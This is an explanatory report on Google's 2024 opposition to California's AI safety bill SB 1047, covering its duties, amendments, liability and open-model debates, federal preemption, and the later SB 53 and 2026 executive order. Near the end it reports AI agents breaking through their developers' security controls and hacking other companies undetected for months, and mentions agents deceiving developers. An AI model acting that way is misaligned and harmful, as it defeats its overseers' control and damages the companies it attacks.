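# Google's opposition to California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024

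## What the bill required and what Google sent to legislators

In 2024 Google wrote to California legislators opposing Senate Bill 1047 and took the formal position "oppose unless amended". The bill would have required the companies behind the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions, and would have let the state's Attorney General sue companies that did not. The legislature passed it at the end of August, after its author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, had dropped or softened several of the parts that AI companies disliked. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and gave his reasons in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

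### Which models, which harms

Nearly all of the bill's duties fell on the developer, the company that trains a model, rather than on businesses that build products on it or people who use it. The duties applied only to a "covered model". Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if its training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and required computing power worth more than $100 million at market cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model (trained it further to change what it does) became the developer of a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state body called the Government Operations Agency could change the operation thresholds by regulation, but not the dollar thresholds, which changed only with inflation.

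The bill was aimed at the next generation of models. *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

The same staff were less comfortable with the bill's fine-tuning threshold. Responsibility passed to whoever did the fine-tuning only at 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that, the original developer had to vouch for its model, even after modifications that used almost a third as much computation as the training that brought it under the bill. Staff doubted that any developer could do this. They noted that, according to OpenAI, its models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, perhaps 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), while leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's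 original training at 13 trillion tokens.

The bill also covered copies of a covered model, which it called "covered model derivatives." These included unmodified copies, modified copies, and copies combined with other software. Read literally, the final text's category for fine-tuned copies included only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That may be a drafting error, because the bill's testing duties extended to all "post-training modifications," including fine-tuning.

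What developers had to guard against was "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
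- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

A model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The harm did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find the dangerous information elsewhere, or if the model was one component of larger software and had not materially contributed to what that software could do.

### What developers had to do

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. Most of the bill's scheme depended on this protocol. The developer chose its contents, but had to include protections, a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, an explanation of how the tests accounted for later modification, and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down.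 The protocol had to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request.

Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

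The shutdown duty covered training runs, the model, and derivatives, but only those the developer controlled. Developers of open models publish the trained parameters (the "weights") so that other people can run and alter them on their own machines, and the duty did not extend to those downloaded copies. The duties to test and to put in safeguards had no such limit, and the argument over open models was largely about those duties.

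The bill also required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Each developer had to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. The main duties of companies that rent out very large computing clusters were to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model and to be able to cut them off.

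The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could sue for civil penalties, damages and court orders. The penalty for a first safety violation could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of other companies with similarly powerful models. A developer could not use contracts to shift its liability to customers.

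The whistleblower provisions barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. These provisions were broader than the rest of the bill because an employee could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, covered or not, even if the employer had broken no law. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would give researchers and start-ups access to machines they could not afford. It only set up a consortium to design the cluster, and only if the legislature provided funding.

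### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The early version was stricter in some ways than later ones. Under the 20 March text, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. The developer had to certify that determination under penalty of perjury. The bill did not yet have a $100 million floor, and a model below the computing threshold could still be covered if it performed like one above it. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.

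By June the bill included the cost floor, and the determination had become a "limited duty exemption" under which developers still had to certify the safety of a model that did not yet exist. The Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption on 18 June, so every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and assess risks. It also required outside audits, then set to begin in 2028, and rewrote the shutdown clause to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control. The Assembly Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 2 July and worked on enforcement, whistleblower rights and the definition of critical harm. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which gathers the bill's texts, analyses and roll calls, lists the votes as 8 to 0 in the privacy committee, 9 to 1 in Judiciary and 11 to 3 in Appropriations.

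The largest concessions came on 15 August, as the bill went through Appropriations, and appeared in the text of 19 August. Some responded to requests from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Its letter had objected to "broad pre-harm enforcement", meaning penalties or court orders for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. The table compares the June and July versions with the text that the legislature passed.

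| Provision | Before 15 August | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | A protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the developer's models and derivatives pose no unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing a model or derivative that poses such a risk |
| Perjury | Annual certification of compliance under penalty of perjury | Annual signed statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
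| Frontier Model Division | A new state office to review certifications, accredit auditors and update the computing thresholds | No division; statements go to the Attorney General, and the Government Operations Agency writes regulations for a nine-member board to approve |
| Pre-harm enforcement | Civil penalties available without any harm (June text) | Penalties for safety violations only after harm or on an imminent threat to public safety; court orders still available for any violation |
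| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost | The same, plus a cost above $10 million |

"Reasonable care" comes from negligence law and means taking the precautions a reasonable developer would take. The older phrase, "reasonable assurance", sounded more like a guarantee, although the June text said it did not mean full or practical certainty. How much the change helped a company like Google depends on how it affected the company's liability.

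The amendment narrowed the Attorney General's power to act before harm occurred but did not end it. According to the privacy committee's staff summary, the June text required actual harm or an imminent threat for an injunction or a shutdown order, but not for a civil penalty. The final text more or less reversed these requirements. Harm did not have to be "critical" to allow a penalty, and a violation that injured one person or damaged property was enough.

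Further amendments followed on 22 August. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. The Senate had to vote again on the amended text, and approved it the next day by 30 to 9. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists the bill as reaching Governor Newsom on 9 September, three weeks before he vetoed it.

### Google's stake and its letters

Google was likely to fall under the bill in more than one role. It trains the Gemini family of frontier models, whose successors were obvious candidates for coverage, and it rents out computing power on the scale that the cluster rules addressed. It also publishes open models under the name Gemma, which were far below the threshold. Google had given away AI software before Gemma, including BERT, a language model that it released as open source in 2018 and that laid groundwork for the systems behind ChatGPT.

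Google had already promised to do much of what the bill required, though nobody could sue over a voluntary commitment as they could over a breach of the bill. It was among the companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had published a Frontier Safety Framework. The privacy committee's staff called the bill's requirements "not onerous" because its risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers claimed to follow already.

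There is little record of what Google sent to legislators. Google is missing from the list of opponents in the analysis for 18 June, but the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis from around the 2 July hearing lists it under "Oppose Unless Amended", so it probably registered its position between the two. If so, it was responding to one of the June versions of the bill, which still contained the perjury clause, the Frontier Model Division and the "reasonable assurance" standard. California committee papers conventionally use that label for organisations that might drop their opposition in return for particular changes. Google's position was milder than that of IBM and many trade associations, which opposed the bill outright, but stronger than that of Meta, which is listed under "Concerns" in the same analysis. The analysis does not give the amendments Google wanted, so it is hard to judge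 how far the August concessions met its terms.

No full text of a Google letter seems to be publicly available. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, a CalMatters story from the days before the Appropriations vote, quotes one passage, in which Google wrote that the bill would make "California one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The story refers to lengthy letters from Google, Meta and Microsoft to "lawmakers" but gives no date, signatory or named recipient for Google's. The story's timing shows that Google wrote the passage before the amendments of 15 August, about a harsher bill than the one Newsom vetoed.

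The companies wrote little about whistleblowers in their letters, according to The Markup, and Google declined to comment when CalMatters asked about the bill's whistleblower provisions. In June, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had publicly called for stronger protection for people who report dangers at AI companies. They argued that existing law mostly covers reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

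## Liability and open models: who should answer for misuse

Google reportedly objected to SB 1047 because it wanted rules for people who exploit AI systems to do harm, not for developers. This account comes from Nguyễn (2024), *California is eyeing legislation that would make AI firms ensure their systems*, an Associated Press story of 2 July, in which the reporter paraphrased Google and Meta together. The only published passage of Google's own letter is about California's appeal as a place to do business and does not mention liability.

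Trade associations made the detailed argument, most fully in a letter of 26 March from CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, on behalf of a coalition that included TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Software and Information Industry Association. Google probably supported these groups at the time. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists all four, but this does not prove membership in 2024. There is closer evidence for CalChamber, as LobbyMap, which tracks corporate lobbying on climate policy, reported in a profile from September 2024 or later that a Google executive sat on CalChamber's board.

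CalChamber's letters do not necessarily represent Google's position, since Google says on its *Transparency* page that working with a group does not mean endorsing all of its positions. The associations' reasoning is at best a guide to what Google's lobbyists may have been thinking.

### The case for targeting users

The argument has four steps:

1. People can misuse a general-purpose model, or alter it until it does things its developer never intended.
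2. The developer cannot foresee or control all of those uses.
3. Making the developer liable for them would deter useful releases more than it would prevent harm.
4. The law should therefore target harmful use. In CalChamber's words, "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm".

Hardly anyone disputed that people can misuse and alter models. SB 1047 was written on that assumption, so it required developers to explain how their tests accounted for later modification. CalChamber gave the example of a stranger who fine-tunes a model on data about chemical or biological weapons that the original developer had left out.

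Developers cannot foresee every misuse, but the bill did not require them to. Its duties concerned critical harms, left out information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and in the final text mostly required reasonable care. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged Assembly members to vote no on 23 August, compared developers to engine makers who would be "automatically liable" for any harm from a car that somebody else built around a sound engine. But liability under the bill was not automatic, because the state could not win a penalty without proving that the developer had broken one of its duties. A fairer comparison would be an engine maker that has to test for a few catastrophic failures before selling its engines, including failures that other people's modifications might cause.

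Supporters could also reply that the developer is best placed to run such tests. It has the model before anyone else, knows how the model was trained, and has already spent more than $100 million on computing power. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection narrowed the definition of "developer" to focus on those "in the position to comply" with the bill. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, objected to parts of the bill on behalf of open-source developers, but argued that responsibility should reflect each party's ability to cause or reduce harm. That principle would limit the original developer's responsibility but still leave it with some, because the developer decides what the model learns and whether to publish it.

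The claim that liability would deter open releases has the least evidence. According to The Markup, Meta argued that developers would be less willing to release open software if they feared liability for every use of it, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Neither estimated how many releases the bill would prevent or how much harm it might avert. The best open models in late 2026 are Chinese, but SB 1047 cannot be the reason, because Newsom vetoed it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, said that AI companies were merely facing the same standards as makers of nearly all other products. That is a fair description of the reasonable care requirement, but most manufacturers do not have to publish a protocol for preventing catastrophes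 and have it audited.

It also does not follow that the law should target only users. The bill left other laws in place, so the state could have pursued both the attacker and a careless developer. CalChamber itself wrote that existing law already holds bad actors accountable. If so, "target the users" largely means keeping the law as it was. That may be enough for fraud or harassment, but it is much less satisfactory for critical harms, because an attacker who causes mass casualties or $500 million of damage may be abroad or dead, and is unlikely to be able to pay.

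### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Opponents often described the developer's duty as a guarantee. In a joint letter to legislators in June, the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a policy research group, objected that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused", even before training. The bill required "reasonable assurance", a standard short of certainty but still demanding. The June text also required the developer's protocol to identify tests good enough to support that assurance. If nobody knew how to test for some danger, even a careful developer might have been unable to comply.

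The final text of SB 1047 applied a standard of reasonable care to developers' conduct, including their testing. A company could meet that standard by doing what a careful competitor would have done, even if it was still unsure about its model. This was a real concession to companies worried about misuse they could not predict.

Legislators softened other wording after June. They changed "enable" to "materially enable" in describing a model's role in a critical harm. The June text banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause such harm, and the final text changed "can" to "will". The final text also excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model did not cause or materially enable. CalChamber acknowledged changes on perjury and the timing of training, but said the core problems remained.

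Much of the duty of care in SB 1047 already existed in California law. Section 1714(a) of the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024) argued that SB 1047 largely wrote this duty into a statute. He added that the software licences open-source developers use to disclaim liability do not override tort law.

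Lessig is right about the standard, but the bill went beyond negligence law in how the state could enforce it. A negligence suit normally requires an injured person, whereas the Attorney General could have asked for a court order before anyone was hurt. A developer facing a negligence suit could also argue that a stranger's crime was unforeseeable and broke the link between its carelessness and the injury. How courts would apply that defence to AI models was unsettled in 2024. The defence would have been hard to make under SB 1047, because the bill required developers to look for that kind of misuse.

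CalChamber was therefore right that the bill added legal risk, but it described that risk less accurately. Writing to Newsom on 6 September, after the amendments, CalChamber (2024) still complained of liability "regardless of culpability". Most of the final text does not support this, but one clause might. It banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with no exception for developers who had taken reasonable care. A developer that tested diligently but missed a danger could arguably have broken the ban by releasing the model. A court would probably have read "unreasonable risk" to mean a risk that a careful developer would have noticed, but the bill did not require that reading.

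The complaint about vagueness is stronger. CalChamber asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out later misuse by a third party. Under the bill's wording it could, because the bill prohibited only unreasonable risks. It was harder to say how much risk was unreasonable, because there was little established practice to consult. House Science Committee Democrats wrote to the Assembly's Speaker on 19 August that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped".

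Under the final text, courts would have compared a developer's protocol with those of its peers, and developers would have had to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute. Google would probably have been one of the handful of companies compared, which would have given it a large influence over what counted as reasonable. Courts have applied negligence law to other new technologies in much the same way, case by case. But the first company to go to court would have learned the standard only from the judgment, when it could owe hundreds of millions of dollars in damages.

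### Open models and the shutdown duty

A company that runs a model on its own machines can watch for misuse, fix weaknesses and cut off customers. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot do any of this for copies that other people have downloaded, or recall them. Those people can fine-tune away the safeguards and share the result. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes a letter in which opponents complained that companies would bear some responsibility for whatever others built from a downloaded model, despite having little or no control over it.

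This loss of control can support either side. Opponents concluded that the developer should not be liable for the copies. But if nobody can recall a dangerous model, the developer's last chance to prevent harm is before publishing it, which is more reason to require care then.

The bill would have been harder on open models than on closed ones. A company selling access to a model could count its filters and account bans as safeguards. A company publishing the weights would have to assume that some users would remove any safeguards they could, so it might need to remove the dangerous ability itself or keep the weights private. Lessig overstated the case when he wrote that nothing in the bill would "restrict access" to open models. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and publishing a model's weights might make its risk unreasonable. The bill was meant to restrict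 access to models that could help someone build a weapon, but developers might also have withheld safe models because they could not tell how a court would judge them.

Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI institute, called the proposal "troubling" and feared that it would concentrate AI in a few large companies. Bloomberg Law noted that the institute receives some of its funding from technology companies, including Google and IBM.

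None of the open models that Google had released by the end of 2024 would have met the thresholds. Nguyễn reported that no AI model had reached the $100 million cost threshold as of July. Google's largest Gemma model that year had 27 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fiftieth of the bill's computing threshold. Google's interest in this part of the dispute therefore concerned models it might publish later. Meta had more at stake, with more than 300 million downloads of its Llama models.

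Part of the dispute over shutdown concerned wording that was later changed. In March CalChamber objected that requiring developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models would be unworkable for models that anyone could download. An intermediate version of the bill exempted some copies depending on their licence, but CalChamber found the exemption hard to interpret. The privacy committee dropped the licence test in June. Staff explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

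The shutdown duty in the final bill did not cover copies of a model on other people's machines. The duty to report safety incidents had a similar limit for derivatives, which partly addressed CalChamber's complaint that developers of open models would have to monitor every downstream use. But cloud companies would still have had to be able to cut off very large customers, including any models those customers were running. A cloud company such as Google, rather than the model's developer, could therefore have cut off someone running an open model at that scale.

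Lessig went further and argued that the shutdown rule would help open models. He compared it to requiring circuit breakers in an electrical grid. A business that builds on an unreasonably dangerous model could itself face a lawsuit, so it should prefer a model that someone can stop. But Lessig also pointed out that the duty applied only to models the developer controlled. If a business downloaded the weights and ran the model itself, the original developer would not have to be able to shut that copy down. The business might still benefit from the developer's testing, and it could read the published safety protocol before choosing a model. Those benefits are a better argument than the shutdown rule that the bill would help open models.

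### A hypothetical: two fine-tuned copies and one attack

Suppose Company A trains a covered model and publishes the weights. B, who has no connection to A, fine-tunes one copy using $2 million of computing power. Later C, who also has no connection to A, fine-tunes a separate copy of the original using $12 million. Attackers then use both versions in a cyberattack on a power grid that causes $600 million of damage. The table shows who would have owed what under the bill's final text.

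| Party | Status | Duties under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| A | Developer of the original covered model | Protocol, tests that account for fine-tuning, safeguards, audits and compliance statements; no duty to shut down copies it does not control |
| B | Not a developer | No developer duties; other civil and criminal law still applies |
| C, if it used fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations | Not a developer; its version is a derivative of A's model | No developer duties; A's duty of care extends to this version |
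| C, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Developer of a new covered model | The full set of developer duties, beginning before the fine-tuning starts |

C's $12 million is above the $10 million cost threshold for fine-tuning, but it might not buy enough operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then $12 million buys only 1.2 × 10^25, less than half of what C would need to become a developer. C would reach that amount only if the price of 10^26 operations had fallen to $40 million or less. The price could also be in dispute. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, told Newsom that an "average market price" for cloud computing would be difficult or impossible to determine, because large customers negotiate their own terms and discounts. The final text let C reasonably assess the cost itself, and an estimate 17 percent lower would put C below the cost threshold.

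A could still be held responsible even if C became a developer, because A's protocol had to address the risk that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a way that could enable a critical harm.

B's version might not count as a derivative, because the definition, read literally, left out cheap fine-tuning. This would probably not help A much, because A's tests had to account for cheap modifications as well as expensive ones, and the state could argue that A's original model had materially enabled the attack. B's version might still count as a derivative if somebody had combined it with other software, as the attackers may well have done.

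A court would then have to decide whether A had taken reasonable care. If A had, the size of the damage would not by itself make it liable, though the state might still argue that A had broken the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. If A had been careless, the state would still have to link the carelessness to the damage. If A had skipped a safeguard that B and C could have removed in an afternoon, it could argue that leaving the safeguard out made no difference.

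The court would also need to establish what each version did. To count as this kind of critical harm, a model had to carry out the cyberattack or give precise instructions for it. Helping the attackers write emails would not be enough. If the court attributed $400 million of the damage to one version and $200 million to the other, neither would reach $500 million alone. The state could add the two together against A, since both versions came from its model, but that would be harder against C.

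A's maximum civil penalty for a first violation would be 10 percent of its computing cost, or at least $10 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, which could be far larger than the penalty given $600 million of losses. If C was a developer and had broken its own duties, the court would have to decide which computing costs to count in setting C's penalty. The maximum would be $1.2 million if the court counted only C's fine-tuning, but more than $11 million if the "computing power used to train the covered model" included A's original training.

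## Whether California should act before Congress

Many opponents of SB 1047 believed in federal primacy, the view that Congress and federal agencies, not states, should regulate frontier AI. But in 2024 they had little basis for claiming preemption, the legal doctrine under which a federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it or enters a field Congress has kept for itself.

In 2024, no federal statute set safety duties for developers of frontier models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training the riskiest models and to share their safety test results, but it did not stop states from requiring more. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing voluntary guidance for developers. A company might have argued in court that the bill conflicted with an older federal law in a particular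 case, or that it burdened trade between states, but it is not clear that either argument would have defeated the whole bill.

### The argument for waiting

Trade associations developed the argument most fully. On 8 May 2024 SIIA (2024), the software industry's association, wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee with CalChamber, TechNet and seven other groups. They said that AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level", because some of the issues cross national borders and NIST was already working with other agencies on testing guidelines for large models. They warned that if California wrote its own rules, developers would be unsure which standards to follow and some would move to other states. On paper, at least, the groups were asking California to wait rather than stay out permanently. They wanted it to let NIST finish before considering safety protocols tied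 to NIST's standards.

The complaint about conflicting standards had some merit in May. The bill would then have created a Frontier Model Division to devise its own safety tests. Its rules for cloud companies also overlapped with customer checks that federal agencies were drawing up under Biden's order, so a company like Google might have had to vet the same customer twice. By the end of August, legislators had dropped the Division but kept the cloud rules. That version would have required developers to consider federal guidance when writing their safety protocols. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations was also the main threshold in Biden's order.

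The associations did not soften their position in response. CalChamber told Assembly members in August that "the federal government IS acting" and pointed to draft guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had released in July.

Google itself said much less on the subject in 2024. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that Google belonged to TechNet, but the published passage of Google's letter does not argue that AI safety should be left to the federal government. OpenAI was the AI company that openly made that argument, telling Wiener that serious AI risks were national security issues for the federal government. After the veto, Google said that it hoped to work on safeguards with both Newsom's AI initiative and the federal government, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), which leaves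 room for both state and federal rules.

The federal government has advantages over California in regulating AI. It can test models using classified knowledge about weapons that it cannot share with the state, and it can negotiate with other countries. These advantages would make a federal law better than a state law, but they do not justify having no state law in the meantime. To justify that, opponents also had to show that federal rules were on their way, or that a conflict between state and federal rules would be worse than having neither.

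### Wiener's reply

Wiener told Lovely that he too would prefer "one strong federal law" but did not expect it, since Congress had barely regulated technology in decades, apart from its law on TikTok. He also had a more specific reason for doubt, because the Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, as The Markup reported. That order was the source of the federal standards that the associations wanted California to wait for.

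His main precedent was California's 2018 privacy law, which followed years of federal inaction. He said technology companies had warned that everyone would leave the state, but California instead "set a standard". This is a fair answer to people who predicted an exodus, but it is less reassuring about conflicting rules, because by 2024 Congress had still not passed a general privacy law and more than a dozen other states had written their own. The associations feared the same outcome for AI.

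In its September letter, CalChamber urged Governor Newsom not to let "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" rush the state. California could act the following year, and CalChamber said it would support an executive order or a bill then, perhaps one that built on the AI Safety Institute's standards. This was a reasonable offer if a year's delay would do little harm and the associations meant to back the later bill.

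### What Washington did next

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the requirement to report training runs and test results. In May the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill in July, 99 to 1.

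In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override such laws, with exceptions for child safety and a few other areas. A president cannot preempt a state law by executive order alone, so preemption still depended on Congress and the courts.

Congress had produced drafts but no frontier safety law by late 2026. This supports Newsom's complaint that September, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), that federal action was "not forthcoming", although he is a political opponent of the president. *Senate's Proposed AI Kill Switch Could Give Washington Veto Power* (Ehsan, 2026) described a proposal the same month to let federal regulators block powerful models before release. Such a law would go well beyond SB 1047, which did not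 require developers to get anyone's permission.

The premise that federal rules were coming turned out to be wrong. It had some basis in August 2024, when draft guidance existed and the election was undecided. But the federal effort relied on voluntary guidance and an order that the next president could cancel alone, and the associations knew that one of the two parties had promised to cancel it.

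### Google's requests since 2024

Google stated its own view of state laws much more plainly after the election. In its March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan, Google asked the federal government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". In the longer paper, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it urged the White House to support federal legislation to do so.

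Google may have changed its mind, or it may have held this view in 2024 and left its associations to express it. Its request went further than theirs. They had asked California to wait for federal standards, whereas Google asked for legislation to override state rules two months after Trump had revoked the order behind those standards. In the same sentence, it called for a "risk-based approach to AI applications based on existing regulations". If Congress had removed the state safety duties without adding new ones, frontier developers would have been subject to little more than existing law.

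Google has been willing to work with states on other kinds of AI law. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story from September, described the company as helping to draft state rules for chatbots while pushing for loopholes. This is compatible with the 2025 request, which singled out frontier development. It is less clear whether, by late 2026, Google still wanted Congress to override state frontier laws.

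### California after the veto

Newsom never accepted that California had to wait for Congress. In his veto message, he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided the state had evidence to support it (Governor of California, 2024). To gather that evidence, he convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li. Its June 2025 report focused mainly on transparency. It recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, that outsiders evaluate their models, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

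Wiener wrote SB 53 to put these recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Wiener's office presented it as codifying voluntary safety commitments that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. It was much weaker than SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from the last week of the session, described its approach as "very light-touch".

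| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue is above $500 million |
| Precautions | Reasonable care, and no release if an unreasonable risk remains | Publish a safety framework and follow it; the developer decides what it contains |
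| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, though developers must describe their use of outside evaluators |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million |

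The penalties differ more for more expensive models. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. The Attorney General could also have sought damages.

SB 53 partly addresses conflicting rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule that meets certain conditions, and developers can then report incidents under that rule instead of California's. The law also stops cities and counties from writing their own frontier AI rules. California could have added provisions like these to SB 1047 without waiting for Congress.

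To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association as opposed unless amended. Committee staff cautioned that some groups' positions might not reflect the latest changes. Even so, the continued opposition makes it harder to believe that the associations had only wanted California to wait a year.

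Google's position on SB 53 is unclear. The committee's summary of positions names Anthropic as a supporter but does not mention Google.

By September 2026, Newsom wanted AI rules that went beyond transparency. AI agents had broken through their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, sometimes for months before anyone noticed. SB 53 was badly suited to such incidents because legislators had narrowed its reporting duty to cover a loss of control only if it killed or injured someone. A break-in at another company might not have had to be reported unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

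Governor Newsom therefore ordered California's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The agency had to consider a wider definition of reportable incidents, independent auditors working inside the laboratories, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026) noted in the CalMatters story *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that this revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. But the order imposed no new safety duties on developers. Its other deadlines, in 2027, were for the state to carry out two new laws on AI auditors and independent verifiers.

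The agency's recommendations go beyond SB 1047 in some respects. That bill would have had each developer write its own protocol. According to the Governor of California's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The legislature would still have to pass most of them.

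### Would AI companies have left?

Google warned that SB 1047 would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The European Union had already passed an AI law with a lower computing threshold, 10^25 operations, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June 2024. But few other places had any binding rules for frontier models, so even a modest law might have placed California among the least favorable jurisdictions without doing much damage.

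The damage would have come from companies leaving California or keeping products out of it. Other opponents raised both possibilities. SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association told Newsom that the bill would "inevitably" lead innovators to consider doing business elsewhere (SIIA and CTA 2024). House Science Committee Democrats thought companies might incorporate in another jurisdiction or withhold models from California, as Meta had recently withheld some of its models from Europe.

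Leaving California would not have helped Google much, because the bill applied to developers doing business in the state, wherever they were based. Google could have trained Gemini in Texas and still had the same duties. To avoid them, it would have had to give up its customers in the world's fifth-largest economy. Withholding particular models is a more plausible response, especially for open models. Because a developer cannot easily keep those out of one state, Google might have had to withhold them everywhere.

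CalChamber put the risk to the state's future tax revenue in "the realm of tens of millions of dollars", but showed no calculation. California's annual budget was about $300 billion, so this is a surprisingly small estimate if the associations really expected the AI industry to leave.

Better evidence would be a developer delaying a model in California while releasing it in other states, or moving research teams out and showing that the law was the reason. A fall in California's share of AI investment and new AI companies would also count, particularly if it began soon after the law passed. The share matters more than the total because the total could rise during an AI boom even if California were losing business to other places.

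The available figures show no such fall, but they are crude. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom said California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and in his September 2026 order he said it had 32 of the top 50 private AI companies. CalChamber's count in 2024 was 35. Lists of private companies leave out Google, which is publicly traded, and a company can keep its headquarters in San Francisco while opening new research teams elsewhere.

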